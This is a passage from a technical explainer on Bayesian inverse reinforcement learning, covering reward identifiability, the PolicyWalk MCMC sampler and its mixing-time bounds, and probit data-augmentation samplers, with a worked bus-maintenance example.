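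The prior mean of the reward also shifts, because the map subtracts the value of the best next state, and the best of several random values tends to be high. With γ = 0.9, a state with a single exit has an expected reward of 0, but a state whose ten actions lead to ten other states has an expected reward of about −1.4. Under this prior, states with many exits therefore have lower expected rewards, an assumption few observers would make in advance.

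Independent priors on rewards, by contrast, make values correlated, because states that lead to the same places share their future rewards. Bajgar and colleagues keep the prior on rewards but approximate the posterior over Q, modelling the correlations explicitly. Suppose an action has one possible next state, γ = 0.95, and the observer's uncertainty about the action's value and the next state's value has a standard deviation of 10 for each. The reward then has a standard deviation of 13.8 if the two values are independent, but only 1.5 if their correlation is 0.99. An observer can therefore be very unsure of long-run values and still know the reward for a single step quite well.

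An observer's outside knowledge is usually about rewards, which favours putting the prior there. Priors on values make computation easier and suit an observer who mainly wants to predict choices. Singh and colleagues use a Gaussian prior on V that treats all states alike and makes the values sum to zero, and Sell and Singh define their prior through a neural network with random weights.

### Ten choices between two states

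In a small example of what choices can settle, an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions, one leading to a state called left and the other to a state called right. The values of the two states have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The expert adds independent Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to each value and picks the action with the larger result.

Let D = V(right) − V(left). The difference between the two noise terms has variance 2, so the expert picks right with probability

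p = Φ(D/√2)

Before the observer sees any choices, D is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so D/√2 is standard normal. Applying Φ to D/√2 gives a uniform variable, so the observer starts out considering every p between 0 and 1 equally likely.

The expert now picks right eight times in ten. Each choice of right multiplies the density by p and each choice of left by 1 − p, so the posterior density is proportional to p⁸(1 − p)², which is a Beta(9, 3) distribution. Its mean is 9/12 = 0.75, and its central 90% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.92. Since the value difference is D = √2 Φ⁻¹(p), the corresponding interval for D runs from 0.11 to 2.0, and the mean of D is about 1.03. The probability that right is the better state is 97%.

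The sum S = V(right) + V(left) also has mean 0 and variance 2, and it is independent of D because the two values are normal with equal variances. The likelihood depends only on D, so the posterior for S is the same as the prior.

| Quantity | 90% interval before | After 8 of 10 | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing right, p | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.53 to 0.92 | known exactly |
| Difference in value, D | −2.3 to 2.3 | 0.11 to 2.0 | known exactly |
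| Sum of values, S | −2.3 to 2.3 | −2.3 to 2.3 | −2.3 to 2.3 |

The observer learns the difference between the two values, D, but not their sum, S. Since V(right) = (S + D)/2, its standard deviation starts at 1 and can never fall below 0.71, and the two values become increasingly correlated as the observer learns D more precisely.

The exact independence of S and D is special to this prior. If each value were uniform between −1 and 1, a difference close to 2 would put the two values at opposite ends of the range and S close to 0. Under every prior, however, the data leave the distribution of S for a given D unchanged.

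The uniform distribution for p also depends on the values having the same variance as the noise. A vague prior on values, with a much larger variance, implies a strong prior on behaviour. Singh and colleagues set the prior variance to 2,500 in one of their tests, with noise of variance 1. In the two-state example, those settings give a 96% prior probability that the expert picks the same action more than 99 times in 100.

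### Changes that no choice reveals

Larger problems have more directions like S. One is a constant added to every value. Another is the common scale of the values and the noise, which Singh and colleagues fix by setting the noise to σ = 1. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026) face the same problem in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, where they infer the objective of a general optimisation problem. They use a prior over objectives of length one, and prove that their posterior concentrates on the true objective as data accumulate, but only under conditions that make that objective identifiable.

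Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a much larger family of invisible changes in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called a potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the reward may now depend on the next state s′. (This Φ has nothing to do with the normal distribution.) Along any path, the potential added on arrival in a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, after discounting. All that remains is −Φ(s₀) from the starting state. Every action value in a state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), and the differences between actions don't change. Neither do the choice probabilities, whether the noise is Gumbel or Gaussian. Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case in which every state has the same potential.

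This can hide differences in what a manager values. If the garage has a potential of −6 and the other states have 0, the easygoing manager becomes a reluctant one, who hates sending buses in but enjoys the quiet while they are away.

| | Easygoing | Reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Reward: good engine, run it | 13 | 13 |
| Reward: good engine, send it in | 13 | 10 |
| Reward: worn engine, run it | 3 | 3 |
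| Reward: worn engine, send it in | 3 | 0 |
| Reward: in the garage | 0 | 6 |
| Gain from running a good bus | 2 | 2 |
| Gain from sending in a worn bus | 1 | 1 |
| The same gain after the mechanics leave | −1.1 | 0.4 |

We could identify the cautious manager by how often he made mistakes, but the reluctant manager makes the same mistakes as the easygoing one, equally often, so even a century of records would not distinguish those two. But when a repair takes several months, the reluctant manager sends in worn buses and the easygoing one runs them.

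This is consistent with the proof by Ng and his co-authors that shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment, because their theorem applies to rewards that depend on the next state. Under true shaping, the manager would incur the penalty of 3 again whenever a bus stayed in the garage for another month, whereas the reluctant manager incurs it only when sending a bus in. Before the shortage no bus ever stayed a second month, so nothing in the records distinguishes the two arrangements.

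### How much behaviour identifies

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out everything that one policy leaves open. Their expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, proportional to the entropy of the policy, which leads to the Boltzmann formula with a slightly different value function. Suppose the observer knows the expert's choice probabilities π(a|s) exactly. Then for any function V whatever, exactly one reward function gives the expert both that policy and that value function:

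R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a)V(s′)

The result follows from counting unknowns. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n unknowns, one for the value of each state. In the bus example, three of the six rewards remain undetermined even when the policy is known perfectly.

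An innocent-looking choice of V can produce a reward that doesn't help a learner adapt to a new environment. If V is zero everywhere, the reward becomes (1/β) log π(a|s), which only restates the policy. When the transition probabilities change, V = 0 still solves the Bellman equation for this kind of expert, so the best policy under this reward stays the same. A learner with this reward keeps sending worn buses to the understaffed garage, as a clone would. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum entropy methods implicitly make a similar choice by treating the expert as short-sighted.

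Economists had reached this result earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues. It also describes two normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, that pick out a single reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to problems with a fixed number of steps and very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. There too, behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and changes to the reward in situations that the expert has zero probability of reaching.

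If the reward may depend on the next state, it becomes more ambiguous still. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a Boltzmann expert's policy determines the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. For example, a month of running a good engine might bring 13 whatever happens, or 23 if the engine survives and 3 if it wears out. Both rewards average 13 when the chance of wear is one half, but if the chance rises to 90%, the second average falls to 5. Other splits that average 13 at the original odds can give any number at the new odds. The paper proves that this happens for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, so a learner that allows such rewards has no guarantee after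 a move to a new environment. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action removes this problem but not the ambiguity from shaping.

A perfect expert reveals less about their reward than an imperfect one. According to Skalse and colleagues, the behaviour of an expert who never errs shows only which actions are optimal in each state, so any reward that makes exactly the same actions optimal fits equally well. Under their general test, this ambiguity matters only if the rewards that fit the data give different answers to the question at hand.

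### What the state-only assumption buys

The reluctant manager's reward depends on the action, so Ramachandran and Amir's assumption excludes it. For the bus, that assumption is enough to identify everything else. Suppose the observer knows that β = 1 and γ = 0.5, and sees the manager run good buses 88% of the time and send in worn ones 73% of the time. The log odds are about 2 and 1, which under the Boltzmann model are the differences between the action values. For a worn bus, 0.5 × [V(garage) − V(worn)] = 1, so the garage is worth 2 more than a worn engine. For a good one, 0.5 × [½V(good) + ½V(worn) − V(garage)] = 2, so a good engine is worth 10 more than the garage. The values of good, worn and garage are therefore 20, 8 and 10, and the inverse Bellman map gives rewards of 13, 3 and 0, with each set determined only up to a common constant.

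Nothing in the observed behaviour supports the assumption that reward depends only on the state. There are two observed frequencies and two unknown differences in value, so any pair of frequencies would fit some state-only reward. With more actions, there would be more equations than unknowns, and the data could contradict the assumption.

Cao and colleagues give a general condition for identification with state-only rewards, which is simplest when each action's outcome is certain. Two states are linked if the expert can choose between them from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. If instead the environment alternates strictly between day states and night states, adding c to every day reward and subtracting c/γ from every night reward changes none of the expert's choices.

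A deadline can also help identify the reward. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who act for a fixed number of steps. If outcomes are certain and the starting state is fixed, a maximum entropy expert follows each path with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The ratio of two paths' frequencies therefore determines the difference between their totals. The reward of each state and action can then be found by solving a system of linear equations, but the solution is unique, up to a constant, only if the paths are varied enough. Cao and colleagues show that if the expert can stay in the starting state and reach every other state within d moves, any deadline of at least d + 1 steps is long enough to identify the reward in this sense. The extra equations come from the expert's choices, which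 change as the deadline approaches while the reward stays the same.

Random transitions can make it impossible to infer the reward from behaviour. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where the next state is completely random whatever the expert does. A maximum entropy expert there picks actions uniformly, whether one state has a reward 10 higher than the others or all states have the same reward.

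### Watching the expert somewhere else

Since V combines present and future rewards, one remedy is to observe behaviour under the same reward but with different transition probabilities or a different discount factor. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies from two such settings identify the reward up to a constant if the settings differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a plain version of this condition, in which identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first setting and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

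Records from before and after the mechanics left don't quite meet this condition. They separate the reluctant manager from the easygoing one, because the shortage changes what follows a month in the garage. But a potential on the worn state still can't be detected, because worn engines behave as they did before. If the company also changed to engines that wear out at a different rate, the two sets of records would identify all the rewards up to a constant. Records of a second manager in the original garage, with the same rewards and a different known discount factor, would also do this, but it is hard to find two people who differ only in patience.

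Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a perfect expert, whose behaviour also leaves the scale of the reward undetermined. Cao and colleagues report that observing such an expert in several well-chosen environments identifies a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale factor.

These theorems assume the observer knows each policy exactly. With finite records, two settings that barely differ are not much better than one. If repairs took a second month only 2% of the time, a difference in potential between the garage and a good engine would be multiplied by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 in the equations. An error of 0.1 in the estimated action values could then produce an error of 10 in that difference. A Bayesian observer's posterior would be narrow in most directions and nearly as wide as the prior in this one.

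A learner may not need the exact reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that observing experts in environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantees successful transfer even when the reward is not fully identified. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which one player responds to another's policy, and likewise aims only for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one. Even such a reward can be impossible to learn if the learner sees only one fixed pair of policies.

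## The original method: sampling reward functions

The posterior formula gives the relative probability of any two reward functions, but computing a mean or an interval requires a sum over all possible reward functions. If each of the three bus rewards can be any whole number from −15 to 15, there are 29,791 combinations, and a computer can sum over them all. With ten states there are about 820 trillion. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw a sample from the posterior with an MCMC algorithm called PolicyWalk. They mainly want the posterior mean, which they use as their estimate of the reward. They also prove that it is the right reward to plan with.

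### How PolicyWalk moves

PolicyWalk adapts an older algorithm, the grid walk, which Vempala (2005), in *Geometric Random Walks*, describes. The walk takes place on a grid with spacing δ and one axis per state, so each grid point is a complete reward function. Two points are neighbours if they differ by δ in the reward of a single state. PolicyWalk also keeps track of the optimal policy for its current position. It starts at a random grid point R, computes the optimal policy π, and then repeats four steps:

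1. Pick a neighbour R′ at random, which means raising or lowering one state's reward by δ.
2. Compute the value of every action under R′, assuming that the expert follows π afterwards. If no action beats the one that π prescribes, π is still optimal and these values are Q*.
3. If some action does beat it, repair π by policy iteration. This procedure switches each state to its best-looking action, recomputes the values, and continues until nothing changes.
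4. Move to R′ with probability min(1, P(R′|D)/P(R|D)). Otherwise stay at R and keep the old policy.

The walk always moves to a proposed reward function that is more probable than the current one, and sometimes moves to one that is less probable. In the long run, this rule makes it visit each grid point in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited reward functions approaches the posterior mean. When the walk doesn't move, the current reward function counts again in the average.

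### Three steps for a bus manager

Suppose an observer has seen a manager run a good bus three times and send in a worn one twice. The prior is uniform between −15 and 15, β = 1 and δ = 1. The walk happens to start at rewards of 13 for a good engine, 5 for a worn engine and 0 for the garage. With these rewards, the best policy is to run good buses and send in worn ones, but sending in a worn bus is worth only 0.09 more than running it.

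The walk first proposes raising the worn reward to 6. Under the old policy, sending in a worn bus is then worth 11.3, while running it for one more month and then sending it in is worth 11.6. The old policy is no longer optimal, so policy iteration switches the worn state to running. Under the new policy, the bus runs forever and the worn state is worth 12. No other action looks better, so policy iteration stops after one switch. The new rewards make the two observed repairs look like mistakes, and the posterior falls to 0.46 times its previous value. The walk therefore accepts the proposal with probability 0.46, and in this example it rejects it and stays where it is. The next two proposals leave the policy unchanged.

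| Rewards (good, worn, garage) | Old policy still optimal? | P(run good bus) | P(send in worn bus) | Posterior ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 5, 0 | start | 0.927 | 0.523 | | |
| 13, 6, 0 | no | 0.953 | 0.339 | 0.46 | stay |
| 13, 4, 0 | yes | 0.907 | 0.633 | 1.37 | move |
| 13, 4, −1 | yes | 0.933 | 0.568 | 0.88 | move |

With a uniform prior, the posterior ratio equals the likelihood ratio. Each likelihood here is the cube of the first probability times the square of the second. The last move, to a slightly less probable reward function, had an 88% chance of being accepted.

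### What a step costs

Changing a single reward can affect every state's value, because V includes all future rewards. The likelihood depends on Q*, so the algorithm must compute the expert's best actions under each proposed reward function before it can accept or reject it.

Keeping the policy reduces the computation. For a fixed policy, the values are a linear function of the rewards, V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where P contains the policy's transition probabilities. As long as the bus policy is to run good engines and send in worn ones, each extra unit of reward for a worn engine adds 0.36 to the value of a good engine, 1.09 to that of a worn one and 0.18 to that of the garage. The algorithm can look these numbers up until the policy changes, when it needs new ones. Solving N linear equations from scratch takes on the order of N³ operations, so doubling the number of states multiplies the work by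 about eight. Ramachandran and Amir expect policy updates to be short, since the new policy usually differs little from the old one.

The number of steps also grows. A random walk needs roughly 400 moves to travel 20 grid points, and with 1,000 states only one proposal in 1,000 would change any given reward. Moving one reward across 20 points therefore takes about 400,000 steps, even if the walk accepts every proposal. A coarser grid shortens the distance, but Bajgar and colleagues point out that large random jumps are often rejected, while small ones produce nearly identical samples.

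In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim timed the sampler on grids of 24 × 24 cells, divided into regions that each had one unknown reward. The sampler took much longer than their own method, which searches for the single most probable reward function, and the gap was wider with 144 regions than with 36. They report no results for the sampler with 576 or 1,024 regions.

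### Ng and Russell's answer as the peak of a posterior

Searching for a peak was already familiar from Ng and Russell. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write out their problem in full. Among the reward functions that make the expert's policy optimal and stay between −Rmax and Rmax, it asks for the one that maximises

Σₛ gap(s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

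where gap(s) is the difference in value between the expert's action and the next best one. (Ng and Russell leave a factor of γ out of the gap, which only changes the scale of λ.) The problem is convex, so it has no false peaks. Zhu and colleagues solved it for a grid of 256 states in 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the result and the true reward was 0.85, where 1 would mean that the two were proportional.

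Ramachandran and Amir state in Theorem 2 that this algorithm finds the peak of a posterior with a Laplace prior, but they omit the proof for lack of space.

The correspondence is exact for the prior, because a Laplace density is proportional to exp(−|R(s)|/b) and its logarithm is therefore a penalty on the absolute reward. A larger λ corresponds to a narrower prior. Zhu and colleagues show that above a certain λ the best reward function is zero everywhere. In Bayesian terms, the prior is then narrow enough to override the evidence from the expert's behaviour.

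The likelihood matches Ng and Russell's objective less closely. With two actions, the Boltzmann log-likelihood of the expert's choice is −log(1 + exp(−β gap)), which levels off as the gap grows. With β = 1, widening a gap from 1 to 2 adds 0.19, but widening it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. Ng and Russell count both improvements equally, so the two methods can prefer different rewards. Leaving out the normalising term, as Ramachandran and Amir do in their posterior, makes the match worse, because the data term then favours high values instead of wide gaps.

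When there are two actions and β times the gap is close to zero, the log-likelihood is approximately a constant plus half of β times the gap. Theorem 2 then holds approximately if we also exclude rewards that make the expert's policy suboptimal. Choi and Kim get exact results by allowing a more general likelihood, proportional to exp(βf), where f measures how well a reward fits the data. They prove that five earlier algorithms each return the peak of a posterior, with f and the prior chosen to suit each algorithm. For example, Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories corresponds to a uniform prior and an f equal to the estimated value of the expert's behaviour minus the optimal value.

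### Rapid mixing for small rewards

An MCMC sample is reliable only if the random walk has run long enough that its position hardly depends on where it started. A walk is rapidly mixing if the number of steps this takes grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Vempala explains that the danger is a bottleneck, a division of the space into two parts that the walk seldom moves between. A log-concave density, one whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere, has no separate peaks with a region of low density between them.

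The posterior over rewards doesn't have this shape in general. Choi and Kim prove that Q* is a convex function of the rewards, so the log-likelihood is a difference of convex functions and can have several peaks. Ramachandran and Amir themselves describe the posterior as typically multimodal.

To get around this, they rely on a result by Applegate and Kannan (1991), in *Sampling and Integration of Near Log-Concave functions*, for densities that are almost log-concave. Suppose that within a box from −d to d in N dimensions, the log density changes by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. Suppose also that it never dips more than c below the straight line between two of its points. The grid walk then comes within ε of its target distribution in a number of steps of order

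N²d²L²e²ᶜ log(1/ε)

Ramachandran and Amir apply this with a uniform prior and d = Rmax. Every action value lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), and they add up at most N observations, so the log posterior stays within a band of width

c = 2βN Rmax/(1 − γ)

It can't dip by more than the width of the band. The paper's rapid-mixing theorem covers the case where Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Then c stays constant as the number of states, N, grows, L is of order N, and the bound becomes a multiple of N² log(1/ε).

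This proof leaves out the normalising term. Including it changes only the constants in the argument, because with rewards this small the full log-likelihood also stays within a band of constant width.

The condition on Rmax is a more serious problem. With β fixed, it keeps the posterior density within a constant factor across the box, so no reward function can become overwhelmingly more probable than another. For example, if there are 1,000 states, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 0.001, no two actions in a state can differ in value by more than 0.018, so an expert with two options would pick the better one less than 51% of the time. The theorem therefore guarantees rapid mixing when each choice is very weak evidence. It also allows only one observation per state on average, so an observer with ten times the data would need an Rmax ten times smaller.

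With these numbers c = 20, so the bound contains the factor e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The bound is still polynomial in N because this factor doesn't grow with N, but it gives no useful idea of how long to run the algorithm.

### Does rescaling the rewards help?

Ramachandran and Amir reply that the condition on Rmax isn't really a restriction, because one can compute the mean with small rewards and then multiply it by any positive constant. This scales all values by that constant and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

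Rescaling all the rewards doesn't change the optimal plan, but it does change the likelihood, which depends on β times the values. The easygoing manager's values for a worn bus differ by 1, so with β = 1 the manager sends it in 73% of the time. If all rewards are divided by 1,000 and β stays the same, the model predicts that the manager sends it in barely more than 50% of the time. The posterior is then computed for an expert who chooses almost at random. Multiplying its mean by 1,000 afterwards doesn't recover the information lost from the expert's choices, and multiplying its spread by 1,000 gives something close to the prior.

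Modelling the same expert after dividing the rewards by 1,000 requires multiplying β by 1,000. Because c contains the product of β and Rmax, it is unchanged. With βRmax = 1 and γ = 0.9, c is 20N and the bound contains e⁴⁰ᴺ, which has 174 digits for ten states.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee when the evidence is strong, but PolicyWalk may still be fast there, because the bound is only an upper limit. Experiments are needed to find out whether the algorithm works for experts who provide such evidence.

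### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and drew each state's reward independently from a Gaussian distribution. They then simulated two kinds of imperfect expert. One learned by trial and error, using Q-learning, with its learning rate controlled so that it came reasonably close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The other planned only k steps ahead, with k slightly too small for the task. They gave PolicyWalk the experts' trajectories and a uniform prior, which did not match the Gaussian used to generate the rewards.

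They measured how far the posterior mean and the output of Ng and Russell's algorithm each were from the true reward, and how much value the resulting policies lost under that reward. PolicyWalk did substantially better on both measures, for both kinds of expert.

Measuring distance from the true reward favours a posterior mean, because averaging over many candidates pulls uncertain rewards towards the middle of the prior. If rewards are drawn around zero, an estimate of zero in every state is closer to the truth, on average, than an independent draw from the correct distribution, which is about 41% further away. Ng and Russell's algorithm doesn't pull uncertain rewards towards the middle in this way, and the scale of its answer depends on Rmax, which the user chooses freely. Loss of value is a fairer test because it doesn't depend on the scale of the inferred reward. But the imperfect experts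 still violate the assumption of optimal behaviour behind Ng and Russell's method. Zhu and colleagues note that when behaviour is strongly inconsistent with optimality, their version of the method is likely to return zero for every state. The comparison therefore supports allowing for mistakes at least as much as it supports sampling.

Another experiment tested whether PolicyWalk's samples match the true posterior. For an MDP with 16 states, Ramachandran and Amir generated reward functions and collected those that had led the expert to produce the same trajectory. These approximate the true posterior without any walk. They plotted the rewards of two arbitrary states from these functions beside samples from PolicyWalk, and the two sets of points looked very similar. The plotted rewards range from −1 to 1, so the match is some evidence that the walk can work outside the tiny box of rewards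 covered by the theorem. But the comparison was by eye and covered only two of the 16 rewards in a small problem. For the problems with up to 1,000 states, they report neither running times nor the number of steps, so it is hard to tell whether the walk had settled.

The adventure games, in which the Ising prior did better than the uniform and Gaussian ones, also show that PolicyWalk can easily use an unusual prior. Ramachandran and Amir built the games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. A game described by ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 states, and each state has ten neighbours that differ from it in one fact. Nobody can compute the Ising prior's normalising constant directly for a game of this size, but PolicyWalk doesn't need it because it cancels from the posterior ratio. Changing one reward affects only the terms for that state and its ten neighbours,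 so the prior adds almost no computation to each step.

### Concentrating on the states the expert visited

Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to make sampling more efficient by changing how the algorithm chooses which reward to modify. An expert's demonstrations often cover a small part of a large state space, yet PolicyWalk modifies the rewards of all states equally often. Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, explains that changing the reward of a state far from the demonstrations hardly affects the likelihood, so the sampler nearly always accepts the change, and the estimate for that state drifts without becoming more accurate.

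Their version still picks a state at random, but keeps it with a probability that depends on its relevance, and otherwise picks again. A state's relevance is its total similarity to the recorded states, scaled so that the highest relevance is 1. On a grid, the similarity of two states is exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance between them and w is a width that the user chooses. If all states are equally relevant, the method reduces to PolicyWalk.

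They also added a cooling schedule, which raises the posterior ratio in the acceptance rule to a power that increases during the run. As the power increases, the walk becomes less likely to accept a less probable reward function, so it concentrates on the peaks of the posterior.

Michini tested both changes on a 15 × 15 grid divided by walls into five rooms. The true reward was positive in the lower-left room, negative in the central one and zero elsewhere. The expert made 100 trips of 50 moves from the same starting cell, taking the optimal action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. Michini measured how many of the 5,000 moves disagreed with the best policy for the current reward estimate.

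PolicyWalk levelled off at about 500 disagreements after roughly 600 steps. Cooling alone reached the same level about three times faster. With both changes, the walk converged about ten times faster than PolicyWalk and ended with about half as many disagreements, close to the roughly 190 that the expert's random moves would produce even with the true reward. The walk converged faster with a width of 0.1 than with a width of 1, but to a worse result. At 0.1, the similarity between adjacent cells is about 2 × 10⁻²², so in practice the walk changes only the rewards of cells that the expert entered.

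The new method finds a good policy faster, but its uncertainty estimate is worse. A correct sampler should let a remote reward wander, because the data barely constrain it and its posterior is close to its prior. The new method leaves such a reward at its starting value, the peak of the prior, so it looks certain. In this test that value was zero, which happened to be the true reward in most of the grid. Cooling also distorts the spread. Michini's schedule begins by raising the posterior to a power of 25 and reaches 45 after 1,000 steps. If the posterior were Gaussian, those powers would make its standard deviation five to seven times too small.

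Even 600 steps of the original walk are too few to explore a posterior over 225 rewards, because each reward gets fewer than three proposals on average. The disagreements level off once the walk reaches a set of rewards that explains the expert's moves, which can happen long before its samples represent the other sets that could also explain them.

Remote rewards can be relevant. If an expert never enters a nearby room, that is some evidence that the room contains nothing worth having. Michini used a discount factor of 0.93, so a reward 20 moves away still has 23% of its full weight in the expert's decision. The modified algorithm must therefore plan over the whole grid at every step, even though it changes rewards in only part of the grid.

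## Inferring the value function directly when states can be listed

PolicyWalk has to plan at every step because it starts from a reward function. Singh and colleagues avoid this planning by inferring the value function V directly. To choose an action, an expert only has to compare the expected value of the next state under each action. An observer with a candidate V can therefore compute every choice probability without solving the Bellman equation or finding an optimal policy. If rewards depend only on the state and can take any size, every V is admissible, so the observer doesn't need to check the candidate.

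### Choices as a regression

In this model the expert gives each action a in state s a noisy value

u(a) = Σ p(s′|s, a)V(s′) + ε(a)

and takes the action with the largest one. The noise ε(a) is Gaussian, as in the probit model. The formula has the form of a linear regression, which explains an outcome as a sum of known quantities, called covariates, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. Here the transition probabilities are the covariates and the state values are the coefficients. For the bus, the covariates are:

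| Decision | V(good) | V(worn) | V(garage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good engine, run it | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Good engine, send it in | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Worn engine, run it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Worn engine, send it in | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this regression, which statisticians call a multinomial probit, the observer sees only which action had the largest u(a), rather than u(a) itself as in an ordinary regression.

The likelihood uses transition probabilities only for states in which the expert made a recorded decision, whereas PolicyWalk needs them for every state. However, the record provides information only about states one step away from a recorded decision. When an expert avoids a room, PolicyWalk can lower its estimates of the rewards inside. With a prior on V, the same evidence lowers the estimated value of the nearest doorway, but the estimates for states inside the room stay close to the prior.

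The discount factor γ doesn't appear in the likelihood. An observer needs it only to turn values into rewards. Values of 20, 8 and 10 for a good engine, a worn engine and the garage imply a reward of 3 for the worn engine if γ = 0.5, but −1 if γ = 0.9. An observer who only wants to predict the manager's next decision can leave γ unspecified. Working out what to do after the mechanics leave does require γ, because V depends on how the garage works. The observer has to convert each sampled V into a reward and solve the Bellman equation with the new probabilities. This reintroduces some planning, but only once for each sample kept.

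Singh and colleagues also describe a version in which the reward is the sum of a state term and an action term. This adds a coefficient for each action and requires a known γ. It also allows for the reluctant manager, whom we can't distinguish from the easygoing one using the bus records.

### A prior that sums to zero

The prior of Singh and colleagues draws each state value from an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance κ, then subtracts the average so that the values sum to zero. The values are constrained this way because adding a constant to all of them changes no choice. Subtracting the average doesn't change the differences between states, which are still Gaussian with variance 2κ, so the constraint adds no assumption about anything the record could reveal.

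A common alternative in econometrics is to set the value of one state to zero. But if the other values are independent with variance κ, the difference between the chosen state's value and any other has variance κ, while the difference between any two of the others has variance 2κ. The prior then depends on which state the observer picks. Singh and colleagues wanted a prior that relabelling the states would not change. They also wanted it to be Gaussian, which makes a step of their sampler easy.

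Setting σ = 1 fixes the common scale, and the easygoing manager's values are then 2.86, −1.82 and −1.04. (The earlier noise of 1.28 on Q* corresponds to 2.56 on the value of the next state, because γ is 0.5.) The model allows correlated noise, but Singh and colleagues advise against estimating the correlations in most problems. The observer sees only one chosen action at a time, which gives little information about the correlations, and with M actions, estimating them makes the computation grow as M³ instead of M.

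### Filling in the noisy values

If the observer could see the noisy values, inferring V would be a textbook regression. The sampler therefore treats them as further unknowns and draws them too, a technique called data augmentation. It alternates between two steps:

1. Hold V fixed. For each recorded decision, draw a noisy value for every available action, subject to the condition that the chosen action has the largest.
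2. Hold the noisy values fixed. Draw a new V from the posterior of the regression, which is Gaussian.

The second step doesn't need the recorded choices, because the noisy values already determine them. Over many rounds, the sampled V's follow the posterior, and the algorithm never has to evaluate the probit integral.

In the earlier example of an expert who picks right over left eight times in ten, only the difference u(right) − u(left) matters. It is Gaussian with variance 2 and mean D, the difference between the two state values. The first step draws eight positive differences and two negative ones. If these ten differences add up to 11, the second step draws D from a Gaussian with mean 11/11 = 1 and variance 2/11, a standard deviation of 0.43. The posterior standard deviation of D is a little under 0.6, so a few rounds are enough to cross most of the posterior.

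With more than two actions, the constrained draw in the first step is harder. Singh and colleagues first draw the chosen action's noisy value by accepting or rejecting proposals from a Gaussian, then draw the other actions' noisy values from Gaussians cut off at that value. They accepted over 95% of proposals in a small test and between 50% and 90% in a large one.

### Why the plain sampler can stall

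Albert and Chib introduced this two-step sampler for probit regression in 1993. Zens, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Wagner (2020), in *Ultimate Pólya Gamma Samplers*, explain that the sampler can take only tiny steps when the noise is small compared with the differences in value. The current coefficients then almost completely determine the noisy values, which almost completely determine the next coefficients.

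Suppose the expert picks correctly 50 times out of 50, and each state value has a prior variance of 2,500. Any D above about 4 fits these choices almost equally well, so the posterior is very wide, with a standard deviation of about 43. But if D is currently 50, the fifty noisy differences will average 50 give or take 0.2, and the regression will draw the next D within about 0.2 of that average. D therefore moves in a random walk with steps of about 0.3, which needs more than 20,000 rounds to travel 43 units.

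In *Mixing times of data-augmentation Gibbs samplers for high-dimensional probit regression*, Ascolani and Zanella (2025) give an upper bound on the number of rounds. For a choice between two states, the bound is (2 + nκ) times a logarithm that depends on the starting point and the required accuracy, where n is the number of choices and κ is the prior variance. The first factor is 12 for ten choices and a prior variance of 1, and 125,002 for fifty choices and a prior variance of 2,500. The bound holds whatever the expert chose, so it can be far too high for a mixed record. When every choice is the same, though, they prove that it is correct up to a logarithmic factor.

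Their simulations show the same contrast. With a prior variance of 1 and all outcomes identical, the estimated number of rounds rose from 21 to 591 as the data grew from 10 to 600 observations. When the model generated the outcomes, the estimate stayed between 9 and 34.

### Scale and translation moves

Singh and colleagues speed up the sampler with parameter expansion, which uses the same two freedoms that the prior had to fix. After drawing the noisy values, the algorithm adds one random number to them all and multiplies the results by one random positive number. If a worn bus has noisy values of −0.6 for the garage and −2.1 for another month on the road, adding 3 and doubling gives 4.8 and 1.8. Sending the bus to the garage is still the best action, so the new numbers fit the record as well as the old ones.

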